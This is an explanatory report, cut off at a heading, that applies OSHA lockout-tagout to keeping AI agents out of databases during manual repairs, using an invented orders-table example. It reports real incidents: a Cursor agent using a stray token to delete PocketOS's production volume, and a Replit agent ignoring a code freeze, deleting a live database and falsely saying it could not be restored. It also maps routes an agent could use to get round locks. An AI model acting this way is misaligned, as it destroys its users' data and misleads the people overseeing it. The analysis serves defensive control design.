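# Lockout-tagout as a model for keeping AI agents out of systems while people work on them

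## How lockout-tagout works, and the software problem it is asked to solve

Lockout-tagout is a workplace safety practice for people who repair, clean or adjust machines. Before starting, the worker cuts the machine off from whatever powers it and puts a padlock on the switch or valve. Nobody can restore the power until the worker takes the padlock off. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the practice under 29 CFR 1910.147.

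Lockout-tagout exists because a person can be working inside a machine that somebody else can start. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the regulation, describes a worker who was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, while a colleague dusted the control room. The colleague bumped a toggle switch, and the mixer's door closed on the worker's head and killed him. Nobody had cut the power to the switches or shut off the compressed air that moved the door.

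Software engineers now face a similar situation. A person repairs a live database by hand while AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, have access to the same database. How much of lockout-tagout applies here depends on the purpose of each part.

### Where the rule came from

OSHA published its first general industry standards in 1971, adopting most of them from existing industry and federal standards. None of those was a general lockout standard, so OSHA's rules addressed lockout machine by machine, for cranes, power presses, sawmills, bakery equipment and so on. These provisions were inconsistent, and some required a machine to have a place for a lock without requiring anyone to use it. Elsewhere, OSHA mostly had to rely on the "general duty clause" of its founding act. If an employer contested a citation under that clause, OSHA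 had to prove that the hazard was recognized and could cause death or serious harm.

On 17 May 1979 the United Automobile Workers petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard. The petition included case summaries for 22 members whose deaths since 1974 the union connected with lockout. The union also pointed out that modern machines hold energy in hydraulic and pneumatic lines, springs, capacitors and suspended parts, so switching off the electricity may leave much of it behind. OSHA turned down the emergency standard that September and began ordinary rulemaking instead. When the agency asked for public comment in 1980, neither locks nor tags had clear majority support.

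In March 1982 the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards, published a consensus standard on lockout and tagout, Z244.1. OSHA used it as the main basis for the rule it proposed in April 1988. The agency held hearings in Washington and Houston and published the final rule on 1 September 1989, ten years after the petition. OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year. Most of it was due to take effect on 31 October 1989, but OSHA moved the date, and the standard took effect on 2 January 1990, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety professionals.

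### Authorized and affected employees

OSHA's regulation *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* classifies workers by their role in servicing a machine, not by their job title. An authorized employee locks out or tags out the machine to service it. An affected employee is someone whose job is to operate the machine, or to work in the area around it, during the servicing. A press operator is an affected employee while a mechanic works on the press, and becomes an authorized employee when the operator's own duties include servicing it.

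Only authorized employees who are doing the work may put on the locks or tags. They need training in the kinds and amounts of energy they will encounter and how to control them. Affected employees learn the procedure's purpose and use. Everyone else who might pass through the area is taught mainly never to try to restart a machine that carries a lock or tag.

A lock holds the switch or valve in the off position, while a tag in the same place is a warning, such as "Do Not Start", that relies on people to obey it.

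### The required sequence

OSHA fixes the order of the steps as well as their content. Employers write their own procedures and may fit them to their own machines, according to OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, a plain-English guide for the agency's staff, but the order stays the same. Before any lock goes on, the employer or the authorized employee tells the affected employees that it is coming. Then:

1. Prepare. The authorized employee finds out which kinds of energy drive the machine, how much of each there is, what harm it could do and how to control it.
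2. Shut down. Someone turns the machine off by its normal procedure, because a disorderly stop can create hazards of its own.
3. Isolate. The worker finds and operates every device that physically cuts the machine off from its energy, such as a disconnect switch or a line valve. (A push button does not count, since it only signals the machine's controls.)
4. Apply. An authorized employee fixes a lock or a tag to each of those devices.
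5. Relieve stored energy. The worker drains, blocks or disconnects whatever energy the machine still holds.
6. Verify. The authorized employee checks that the isolation has worked and the machine is dead.
7. Work. The repair begins only now.
8. Inspect. When the repair is finished, the worker clears away tools and spare parts, confirms that the machine is intact and makes sure that everybody is out of the way.
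9. Remove. Each lock or tag comes off by the hand of the person who put it on, with one narrow exception for an absent worker.
10. Notify. Affected employees hear that the locks are off before anyone starts the machine.

Two more of the fatal accidents in the 1989 notice show why steps 3 and 5 are separate from step 2. In one, a worker had shut down a waste hogger, a machine that shreds scrap, but the conveyor feeding it was still running. The worker climbed on to clear some paper, fell onto the conveyor and went into the hogger. In the other, two workers had turned off a press brake ten minutes earlier and fitted a metal bar to its flywheel so that they could turn it by hand. The flywheel had not quite stopped, and the bar flew out of their grip and killed a colleague who was watching from a ladder.

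Repairs often need a trial run partway through, and the regulation covers that too. The worker clears the tools, moves people away, takes off the locks, powers up the machine and tests it. Before continuing the repair, the worker must shut the machine down and repeat the isolation from the start.

OSHA requires employers to back the lockout sequence with written procedures, training and inspection. At least once a year, an authorized employee who does not use a given procedure must check that the others are following it. The requirement for written procedures came from experience. One of the seven deaths in the notice happened at a firm with an unwritten custom of locking out for all maintenance. Nobody followed it on the day a trainee reached into a flour mixer and another worker hit the wrong switch.

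### Agents, credentials and principals

The language model inside an AI agent produces only text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, a surrounding program carries it out and passes the result back to the model. For example, the model might ask the program to run a database query. The model uses the result to make its next call, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Cockroach Labs, a database company, reports that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes agents as a stack of four loops with this cycle at the bottom.

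A database requires each request to carry a credential (a password, key or token) that establishes which account is making it. The account is a principal, meaning an identity, human or software, to which a system grants permissions. An engineer is one principal, and a well-run company will make each agent a separate one. But some agents run on the credential of the person who launched them, so the database cannot distinguish the agent from the person. This is a problem for any lock that is supposed to stop agents and let people through.

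An ordinary permission check compares a request with its principal's permissions and allows the change if they match. It doesn't check whether a person is halfway through repairing the same rows. The agent may not have this information either, because the model works from whatever it last read, and a half-finished repair can look exactly like damage.

Companies already put agents close to this kind of data. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that reads live product data when a customer's record is wrong, drafts a correction and posts it to a chat thread, where a person approves or rejects it. Fortune (2026) reported on a deletion that happened while a coding agent was at work, after the safety checks that should have prevented it had been removed. The developer, Grigorev, spoke of "mistakes I made." Fortune added that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission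 before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it carry on to save time. Neither account involves a person in the middle of a repair, so they show only that agents can reach live systems and that safeguards are sometimes off.

Automation was already interfering with people's manual work before language models existed. Much infrastructure runs on automation that stores a description of the intended state of a system and repeatedly changes the system to match it. An article from USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers and engineers, describes Google's version, which repeatedly compares a service's intended state with its actual state and reconciles the two when that is safe. This kind of automation treats a manual change to the actual state as an error. *Production Change Lock*, from GitLab, a company that makes software development tools, documents a "deploy freeze" for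 a single service, which can be used, for example, to keep automation from overwriting a manual rollback.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and the later comparisons all return to it. An online shop has a database table called orders. An engineer needs 90 minutes, from 10:00 to 11:30, to repair it by hand. Three agents can reach the table during that time:

- a billing agent, which keeps orders and invoices in agreement;
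- a coding agent, which can run migrations (scripted changes to the structure of a database);
- a clean-up agent, which deletes old records and already has 40 jobs in its queue when the engineer sits down.

Overnight, a bad release stored the totals of 1,200 orders in cents in a table that uses dollars, so a $40 order is now recorded as $4,000. The engineer corrects 200 orders at a time, dividing each total by 100 and checking the batch against the payment company's records. She makes each batch permanent before starting the next, so the shop can keep taking orders. Each batch takes about 15 minutes.

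The engineer has no lock to keep agents out while she works. At 10:45 she has finished three batches, correcting 600 orders. The billing agent now begins its hourly run. Because the shop's invoices went out overnight with the wrong totals, the agent finds that the 600 corrected orders disagree with their invoices, and it writes the invoice figures back into the table. The database accepts the change because the agent has permission to update orders. The engineer sees nothing unusual and completes the other three batches.

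At 11:30 she adds up the table. Suppose every order was for $40. The total should be $48,000, but it is $2,424,000. She reasonably concludes that her first batches never took effect and runs the correction again on all 1,200 orders. The first 600 are now right, but the other 600, which were already right, have become 40 cents each.

The billing agent stayed within its instructions, and every request it made passed the only test the database applied. The other two agents could also have spoiled the repair. A migration that renamed the totals column at 11:00 would have broken the engineer's script halfway through, and the clean-up agent's 40 queued jobs would have run even if no one had given it new work that morning.

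### Earlier proposals

A brief search found nobody who has proposed lockout-tagout for AI agents under that name. The closest published proposal comes from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on letting agents operate X-ray instruments. It points out that restricting each agent separately does not stop two legitimate users from commanding one instrument at the same time. It recommends a common lock that covers every route for changing the instrument's state, whether agent, graphical interface, notebook or script. Only the holder of the lock can move the instrument, and the system refuses or queues everyone else's requests.

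Part of this already runs at the laboratory's Advanced Photon Source. A server there executes instrument commands one at a time, so it refuses an agent's request to move hardware during a scan. Du and colleagues concede that the server can't block a program that talks to the hardware directly. Their lock also differs from a worker's padlock, which only a person can own and which does not expire on its own. Any caller, including an agent, can hold their lock. It expires if the holder fails, and an operator can revoke it.

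Smaller precedents exist too. jedi.be's *AI Can't Touch This*, a short blog post, noted that Bolt.new and similar coding tools had begun to let users lock chosen files so that the AI could not rewrite them. One commenter, Matthew Skelton, warned that this might bring back the troublesome file locking of Visual SourceSafe, an old Microsoft tool for managing code. Under GitLab's *Change Management*, the two most critical classes of change block deployments and feature-flag changes (switches that turn parts of a product on or off) while they carry an "in progress" label.

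In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, the software writer Hillel Wayne also borrows from industrial safety. He recalls deleting a production database as a junior developer by typing into the wrong one of two windows, then works through the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking of protections against hazards, to see which could have saved him. He finds that the stronger protections are easy to implement in software. His team, for example, turned a rule about deploying only at quiet hours into a line of code that refused to deploy at busy ones. He also points out that the hierarchy was designed to protect people from machines, while software teams use it to protect the machines from people, a difficulty that applies equally to lockout-tagout.

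The engineer in the example is in no physical danger, so the stakes are lower than in the asphalt mixer, and an employer has less reason to stop work. The same mechanism still works when no one is in danger. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, has an "administrative lock and tag" for holding equipment in a particular configuration, and forbids staff to rely on it alone to protect workers. A lock on the orders table is this kind of lock.

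### A table of counterparts

The pairings below are this report's own candidates, and some fit much better than others. None of the sources above presents them as a set. Two terms in the table are new. An enforcement point is the place in a software system where a request is accepted or refused. A human-held lock is a software lock that blocks agents' changes to a resource and that ordinarily only the person who placed it can release.

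| Element of lockout-tagout | Candidate in software | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine under repair | The resource under repair: a table, a code repository, a server | The orders table |
| Energy | Requests that change the resource | Updates, migrations, deletions |
| Energy isolating device | Enforcement point | The database's own check on each write |
| Push button | A pause control, or an instruction to the agent | "Pause" in the billing agent's settings |
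| Lockout | Human-held lock | The database refuses all three agents' writes to orders |
| Tagout | A notice that agents can read and ignore | "Leave orders alone until 11:30" |
| Authorized employee | The person who places the lock and does the repair | The engineer |
| Affected employee | Principals that normally change the resource, and the people responsible for them | The three agents and their owners |
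| Stored energy | Work already started, queued or scheduled | The 40 clean-up jobs |
| Verification of isolation | A harmless trial change under an agent's credential, which should fail | A test update as the billing agent |
| Inspection before release | Checks on the repaired data, and removal of temporary files | Comparing totals with payment records |
| Removal by the person who applied the lock | Release by the person who placed it | The engineer unlocks orders |
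| Notice before and after | Messages to agents and their owners | A message before 10:00 and another after release |
| Group lockout | Several people's locks on one resource | A second engineer joins the repair |

The row for affected employees is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Du and colleagues treat an instrument-control agent as a fallible operator, like the worker at the control panel. But OSHA requires that affected employees get training and a warning, and can expect both to have some effect on people who understand that a colleague might die. An agent can receive the warning as text, but Du and colleagues would not rely on that, because the model may misread or misapply an instruction. They want the controls that matter to work independently of the model. The table therefore lists the agents' owners beside the agents, since the owners can act on a notice as OSHA intends, while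 something outside the agent has to block its access.

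## Isolating the source instead of pressing stop

OSHA does not accept a machine's stop button as protection for someone working inside the machine, even though pressing it is quicker than walking to the disconnect switch. Its definition of an energy isolating device excludes push buttons, selector switches and other devices that act through the machine's control circuit. Many of the usual ways of stopping an AI agent have the same weakness as a stop button.

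### Why a push button does not count

The stop button on a large motor is part of a control circuit, which is separate from the much heavier wiring that carries the power. When an operator presses the button, a relay or a small computer receives the signal and opens the contacts that feed the motor. The supply is still live up to those contacts, so the motor will start again if anything closes them, such as a second control panel, a faulty relay or a colleague who thinks the job is finished. A disconnect switch breaks the supply itself, so no button can start the motor while the switch is open.

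The asphalt mixer must have been standing still while the worker changed its paddles, but its door could still move. OSHA attributed the death to a failure to isolate the equipment from its energy sources. If the compressed air had been shut off and drained, the door would not have moved when the colleague who was dusting bumped the switch.

In four of the seven deaths in OSHA's 1989 notice, including this one, somebody operated a live switch or button while a worker was within the machine's reach. One victim was setting up a vacuum forming machine and set off its starting switch himself as he leaned over the press. Another was cleaning scrap from under a large shear when a colleague hit the button that brought down the blade. OSHA chose the seven cases as typical examples, so they don't measure how common such accidents are.

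In the waste hogger accident, by contrast, the shutdown worked, and the danger came from the conveyor that was still running. A lock on the shredder's own switch would probably not have saved the worker. OSHA traced the death to the operation's lack of any energy control procedure. A written procedure would have listed everything that had to be off before anyone climbed up, very likely including the conveyor.

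### The argument over computer-based controls

Employers have argued for years that the exclusion of control devices is out of date. In May 2019, OSHA asked for public comment on whether to relax it. According to OSHA's summary, employers believe a control circuit is as safe as an isolating device if it has approved components, redundant systems and circuitry designed to stay reliable when a part fails.

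OSHA had already accepted a version of this in April 2016, when it granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a permanent variance, a formal exemption from part of a standard. Workers grinding the rolls on a mill stand used a "trapped key" system instead of locking out the stand's isolating device. The machine could not restart without one particular key, which the workers kept under their control in a group lockbox.

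OSHA compared the system with ordinary lockout on three points:

- whether the exposed workers kept personal control over the restart;
- whether the company could account for everyone at risk;
- whether the workers could check that the power was really off.

OSHA also looked at faults inside the system, such as relay contacts that weld shut, and at attempts to bypass it from outside. When something failed, the system went into a safe state and alerted the operators. The agency concluded that the system protected workers as well as full lockout did, but only for that one task. It based the decision on the system as a whole, not on the quality of its parts.

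The private consensus standard that OSHA relied on in the 1980s has also changed. Its 2016 edition keeps lockout as the main method but permits "alternative methods" if the employer can show that they protect people effectively and has assessed and documented the risks. The committee had in mind tasks that need the power on, equipment that needs power to stay safe, and cases where repeatedly operating an isolating device can add risk. *OSHA Requests Information on Possible Updates to the Lockout/Tagout Standard* (2019), a notice from the American Society of Safety Professionals, quotes the standard's annex on semiconductor factories, which allows robust control circuits where isolation would make the task impossible.

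There are also good reasons to be cautious about control devices. A worker can usually see that a disconnect switch is open, but can't see inside a relay. OSHA acknowledged this, and noted that workers at Nucor could test the system by trying to start the machine. It also thought control devices mostly suited jobs like setting up a machine, rather than taking much of it apart or entering places that are hard to leave quickly. If the safety of a control system depends on the whole design, someone competent has to evaluate each design, which is much harder than checking a switch.

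OSHA's position has shifted back and forth. In 2016, the year of the Nucor variance, it also proposed a change that would have made it harder for employers to show that automated controls were an effective substitute for lockout, according to *OSHA's Proposed Changes to Lockout/Tagout Rule Issued* (2016), a commentary by the law firm Haynes Boone. The index of documents that includes OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation* lists another permanent variance, for Gestamp West Virginia, in 2021, and the revocation of Nucor's in 2023.

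OSHA has been slow to update the general rule. In June 2023 it put the update among its "long-term actions", with August 2024 as a tentative date for a proposal, according to Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023). The government's July 2026 agenda moved the date to November 2026. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the proposal is expected to include computer-based controls. SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* (an NPRM is a notice of proposed rulemaking) reprints the agenda entry, which classes the change as deregulatory and describes the present rule as an unjustified obstacle to innovation. The entry's parts on risks and on costs and benefits are still "under development". The 1989 rule was published 16 months after it was proposed, so the exclusion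 of control devices is likely to remain the law for some time even after a new proposal appears.

### What the energy is in software

The people in this debate discuss presses, mills and robots. None of them extends the argument to databases, so the comparison from here on goes beyond their claims.

To isolate the orders table, the engineer has to know what to cut off. Cutting the server's power would stop her and the shop along with the agents. Cutting off the language model isn't enough. It would keep the agents from choosing new actions, but the clean-up agent's 40 jobs are already in a queue and may not need a model to run.

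The counterpart of energy is better described as the authority to change state, meaning the permission that lets an account's request take effect. The table of counterparts lists it as "requests that change the resource", which works as a rough label, but a request is more like the press of a button. An agent can send any number of requests, and the orders table changes only if the account behind one of them has permission.

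If the engineer withdraws the billing agent's permission to update orders at 10:00, the agent will still send its 600 changes at 10:45, but the database will reject them all. It makes no difference how the agent reasons or how often it tries again, just as the asphalt mixer's toggle switch would have done nothing with the air off. But an agent may hold several permissions or be able to use somebody else's, and withdrawing one leaves the others working, like the conveyor in the waste hogger case.

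Authority also differs from electricity in that it can be copied. An electrician can trace a cable from the machine back to the supply, but a password or token is only a string of characters. Anyone who pastes it into a second file creates a second source of the same access that isn't on any drawing.

Some accounts can also restore their own permissions. In many databases, a table's owner can revoke its own permission to change the table and then grant it back. A coding agent often has to run migrations as the owner to alter the table's structure, and an agent running as the owner can undo the isolation with a single command.

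The most awkward difference is that nobody can run a locked-out machine, including the person repairing it. The orders table has to stay in use, because the engineer repairs it by changing it and the shop has to keep adding new orders. The engineer needs to cut off some accounts and leave others connected, and only a program can tell the accounts apart. That program would be a control device under OSHA's definition.

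So nothing that keeps the table in use is, strictly speaking, an energy isolating device. The engineer is like a semiconductor technician whose task needs the power on, so the questions OSHA asked about Nucor's trapped key apply here. Does the person at risk control the restart? Can she check that the block works? What happens if part of it fails? Can someone get around it?

### Sorting the ways to stop an agent

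In software, a workable rule is to count a method as isolation only if it refuses the agent's changes somewhere the agent's program cannot influence. A method that relies on the agent, or the program that runs it, to behave properly works like a stop button.

An instruction is the weakest kind of stop button. If the engineer tells the billing agent to leave orders alone until 11:30, she only adds a line to the text that the model reads, and the next hourly run may start with fresh text that doesn't contain it. A freeze that exists only as an instruction is really a tag. A reply saying that the agent has paused is not much better. Du and colleagues advise never treating an agent's plan, its memory of an approval or its statement that something is complete as a substitute for the record of what was authorized or done.

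A pause flag is a setting that the agent's program checks before it acts. It is more reliable than telling the model to stop, because ordinary code, not the model, enforces it. But the flag stops only code that checks it. The program may check it only when a run begins, and a script that the coding agent started ten minutes earlier may never check it. Anyone with access to the settings page can switch the agent back on.

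A stop command ends the agent's program. Companies often run such programs under supervising software that restarts them when they stop, so the billing agent could be running again within seconds. The command also doesn't stop work the agent has already handed to another program.

Three other methods act outside the agent:

- **Withdrawn permissions.** The database no longer accepts changes to orders from the agent's account. This works as long as the agent has no other account to use and cannot give the permission back to itself.
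- **A closed network path.** The agent's computer can no longer reach the database. This also blocks credentials the agent has picked up elsewhere, provided that it uses them from the same computer. It doesn't stop another program from acting on the agent's behalf.
- **Refusal by the resource.** The table itself rejects changes from everyone except the engineer, whichever account or program they come from. This is the human-held lock.

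A lock on network access also needs to cover connections that are already open. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a program that limits what an AI agent can do on a Linux computer. It checks access each time data goes out, because a check made only when a connection opens would miss an agent that connected earlier. A database has the same problem if it checks an account only at login and the agent logged in before the lock was applied.

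The buttons are still useful. OSHA's sequence includes an orderly shutdown before isolation, and the engineer should likewise pause all three agents before she locks the table. Unlike a press or mixer, an agent that is refused access may look for another way in.

### Where the routes meet

A human-held lock works only if every route to the resource passes through the point of enforcement. Cui and colleagues explain that the agent's own program is a poor place for enforcement, because a check there can approve a single tool call that then opens a command shell, starts other programs and reads files directly without any further check. They put their enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every program has to go through it to open a file or use the network.

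The X-ray facility at Argonne reached a similar conclusion about instruments. An agent can make several tool calls in parallel, and two commands sent to one motor at the same moment may have unpredictable results. The shared lock that Du and colleagues recommend, and the server that acts as the facility's gateway for commands, are meant to address this. Du and colleagues want software guards that mark an instrument as unavailable and reject further commands while it is busy. The accelerator's control software already uses variables in a similar way, to show when a process is modifying a piece of hardware and keep new automated processes from starting. The researchers also recommend guards in the agent's program, but only to supplement those outside it.

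They also advise giving agents a few high-level tools, such as one that takes an image at a given position, instead of separate commands for motors, shutters and detectors. The facility can then build limits into the tools. They deliberately keep direct access to individual devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup. This access is sensible for an instrument scientist, but it bypasses the gateway, so a lock held there won't block it.

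Doing the same for the orders table requires a full list of routes. The details in this table are invented, like the rest of the example, but none is unusual.

| Agent | Route to the orders table | Account that makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | Updates orders directly in its hourly run | Its own |
| Billing agent | Asks the shop's order service to make the update | The order service's |
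| Coding agent | Runs a migration itself | The table owner's |
| Coding agent | Changes the code repository, and the deployment system runs the migration | The deployment system's |
| Coding agent | Uses a password or token that it finds in a file | Whoever the credential belongs to |
| Coding agent | Tells the hosting company to delete or restore the disk that holds the database | None in the database |
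| Clean-up agent | Deletes old orders directly | Its own |
| Clean-up agent | Relies on its 40 queued jobs, which a separate program carries out | The queue program's |
| Clean-up agent | Deletes an old customer, and the database then deletes that customer's orders | Often the table owner's |

The three agents have nine routes to the orders table in total. If the engineer only withdraws the billing and clean-up agents' own permissions on that table, she closes two of them. The last route listed is easy to miss. Databases can link two tables so that deleting a row in one deletes the matching rows in the other, and some databases carry out the second deletion with the table owner's permission. The clean-up agent could therefore still delete orders after losing all access to the orders table.

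The lock should go on the table itself, because most of the routes meet there. Blocking every account except the engineer's would stop the order service from recording new sales, but the repair concerns only 1,200 existing orders. The database could reject changes to those rows unless they come from the engineer's session, and still let the order service add new ones. This would slightly inconvenience the shop, because a clerk who tried to mark one of the 1,200 orders as shipped at 11:00 couldn't do so until the engineer released the lock.

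A migration that renames the totals column doesn't edit any particular order, so a rule about rows won't block it. The lock has to block changes to the table's structure too. The coding agent and the deployment system must also lose the owner's permissions for the 90 minutes, or either of them could remove the lock.

With all that in place, two of the nine routes remain. The coding agent may find a password that can release the lock, perhaps the engineer's own. Or it may go to the hosting company, where the database's rules don't apply.

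### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent used both of those routes together at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the live database its customers depend on, along with all the backups stored at the same level. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it did this with one call to the interface of Railway, which hosted the data.

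The deletion took nine seconds on 24 April, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system that developers use for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. An account republished on Bubbles adds that the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nothing limited the token to the test system.

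The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did, which is not reliable evidence of why it acted. The article also repeats Crane's statement that the company had not realized the token allowed that kind of access, which is the most important point for a lock. The company eventually recovered the data, according to the article.

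No one at PocketOS was in the middle of a repair, and nobody had locked anything. A lock inside the database would not have stopped the agent, because it deleted the whole volume the database was stored on, including the backups kept there. Only Railway could have enforced a lock against a deletion made this way, and the request it received carried a valid token.

As with the waste hogger's conveyor, the source wasn't on anybody's list. *ContractWarden* can close this kind of route if a person lists the source beforehand. The person sorts named files and folders into three groups: those the agent may use, those it may not touch, and those it may read only by losing the ability to send data out. The model can suggest the sorting, but the person decides, and the agent's task doesn't start until the limits are in place. In all 570 test runs, which covered 19 security properties, the system behaved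 as Cui and colleagues had specified. It slowed programs that mostly read files by about 12 to 13 percent on a virtual machine and 36 to 62 percent on a physical one. The guarantee covers only the files someone has declared, and a person would leave out a forgotten token in an unrelated file.

A safer method is to list what each agent needs and block everything else. The billing agent needs the database and perhaps the invoicing system. If its computer can reach nothing else, it cannot use the hosting company's interface, even if nobody remembered that the interface could delete disks. This is harder for a coding agent. The one at PocketOS may have needed Railway for its work in staging, in which case blocking its network access to Railway would have stopped that work too. PocketOS would then have needed a token that Railway accepted for staging and refused for production.

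## Locks that hold and tags that only warn

A disconnect switch protects a worker only while it stays open. A padlock holds the switch open, while a tag is only a warning not to close it. Most instructions people give AI agents work like tags, since they don't prevent an agent from acting against them.

### When OSHA accepts a tag

OSHA makes the choice between locks and tags depend on whether the isolating device can be locked. A device counts as lockable if it has a hasp or a built-in locking mechanism, or if a worker could lock it without dismantling, rebuilding or replacing it, or permanently changing how it controls energy. A valve with no hasp qualifies if a chain and padlock will hold it shut. The employer uses tags if the device can't be locked. Otherwise the employer must use locks, unless it can show that tags will give "full employee protection", meaning as much safety as locks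 would.

It is hard for an employer to show that a tag protects workers as well as a lock would. The tag has to hang exactly where the lock would have gone, and the employer has to meet every other requirement for tags and add a further safeguard. OSHA lists four examples: removing an isolating circuit element, blocking a controlling switch, opening an extra disconnecting device, and taking the handle off a valve. With any of these, a worker who misses the tag still can't easily restore the power by accident. Blocking a control switch can therefore help to support a tag, even though the switch can never serve as the isolation itself. The employer's accident figures also count, but OSHA said in 1989 that they would be only one part of the evidence.

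OSHA requires a lock to be strong enough that removing it takes excessive force or unusual techniques, such as using bolt cutters. A tag's fastening must attach by hand, lock itself, resist release with a strength of at least 50 pounds, and be impossible to reuse. OSHA's benchmark is a one-piece nylon cable tie. The fastening keeps the tag from coming off by accident, but it doesn't hold the switch in place. The tag must also stay legible in the wet and carry a warning such as "Do Not Operate".

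OSHA requires workers who use tags to be taught that a tag provides no physical restraint, that it works only if everyone in the area can read and understand it, and that it may create a false sense of security. At the yearly inspection, the inspector goes over the procedure with the authorized employees, and if the company uses tags instead of locks, must also talk to the affected employees, because tags depend on their cooperation.

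### The dispute in 1989

The choice between locks and tags was the most contested issue in the rulemaking. OSHA's 1988 proposal would have let employers use either, or both, without saying how to choose. Most commenters and witnesses preferred locks, and many thought only locks were acceptable. The United Automobile Workers described the car industry's practice of "one person, one lock, one key". The chemical company Monsanto said locks were its basic approach and it used tags only for low-hazard work where the worker controlled the energy source. An employee of Armco Steel testified that the company had given up tags because it realized they did not prevent accidents.

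Supporters of locks also argued that people could bypass a tag through carelessness or ignorance, and that tags got lost or damaged. Some claimed that workplaces relying on tags alone had more accidents than workplaces with no safeguard, because workers trusted the tags too much.

The best evidence for tags came from a company that OSHA did not name. Its employees worked more than 488 million hours between January 1980 and September 1988 under a system of red danger tags, with mandatory discipline for anyone who violated it. They had 130 lost-time accidents. Only one was connected with tagging, and it happened because heat passed through a closed, tagged valve and there was no second valve to stop it. The company concluded that safety came from procedures, training and accountability, whichever device workers used.

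This record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the tags contributed. One lost-time accident in every 3.75 million hours is such a low rate that the company was probably unusually careful about everything. It might have done as well with locks, or slightly better. The evidence against tags was no clearer. A draft federal study of 339 accidents in Ohio found that firms where people were hurt had used tags, but it did not establish whether anybody had tagged the machine at the time. Some participants said that nobody had data on accidents involving tagged machines.

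Locks had also failed to protect two of the 833 injured workers in a government survey. One lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other case somebody had spliced in a second line beyond the lock. In the union's own figures on 72 deaths, training was inadequate in 49 cases and procedures were inadequate in 50, with some deaths counted in both groups. OSHA took this as confirmation that the device was only one part of the problem.

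OSHA found that companies that used tags successfully all had detailed procedures, trained their workers thoroughly, repeated the training, and disciplined both workers and supervisors who broke the rules. OSHA thought discipline mattered most, and it was the hardest of these to write into a regulation. A lock depends less on these measures because it stops even a person who has never heard of the procedure.

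The agency therefore made locks the general rule but didn't force employers to rebuild equipment that could not take them. About 90 percent of electrical disconnects could already be locked. For the rest, OSHA lacked evidence on what conversion would cost or whether it might create new hazards. Instead, it required any machine installed or substantially overhauled after 2 January 1990 to accept a lock.

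### A code freeze in a prompt

A code freeze is a period during which nobody may change a piece of software. A freeze announced only in an agent's instructions works like a tag, because it warns the agent but doesn't block changes.

OSHA wrote its ranking for machines, but by the same ranking the orders table should clearly have a lock, because the database can already refuse changes from particular accounts. A written freeze would not be enough by itself. The engineer could type "leave orders alone until 11:30" into the instructions of all three agents, but those tags would be in the agents' text rather than at the table, and an agent may not check its instructions when it reaches the table.

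Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, discovered the limits of such a freeze in July 2025. He was "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. The agent belonged to Replit, a software development platform. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he spent 100 hours on the project and posted about it on X as he went.

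Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) adds that the agent had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had also declared a freeze, and SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, Tom's Hardware reported. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had run destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both development and real use, which his company had not realized. The agent then told him, falsely, that the data could not be restored. The Stack points out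 that Replit's quick-start guide described a way to roll back an app together with its database, and Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reprints an article confirming that the data was recovered.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked. As in the PocketOS case, the agent's own explanation is poor evidence of the cause. Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and his company's account, and a single case can't show how often agents ignore a freeze.

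The accounts also disagree about what the freeze covered. SFist describes an instruction to pause all code changes, but Lemkin called it "a code and action freeze" when he confronted the agent. A human colleague would hardly have taken a code freeze as permission to wipe the database, but deleting records changes data rather than code, so the wording did leave a gap. OSHA requires a tag to mean the same thing to everyone to prevent such gaps.

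Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that each app would get separate databases for development and live use, and that the agent would stay in the development one by default. Replit would also make restoring an app easier, let the agent consult the company's internal documentation, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking code or data. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that none of the changes would enforce a code freeze, which it called impossible within Replit's architecture.

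In OSHA's terms, Replit had isolated the live database but had no lockable switch for the code. OSHA would let an employer use tags on a device that can't be locked, but only with procedures and training to back them up. Lemkin's eleven warnings were no substitute for an extra safeguard, because they all depended on the same agent reading and following them. Taking away the agent's ability to delete tables would have been closer to an extra safeguard such as removing a valve handle.

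### Would a more reliable agent be enough?

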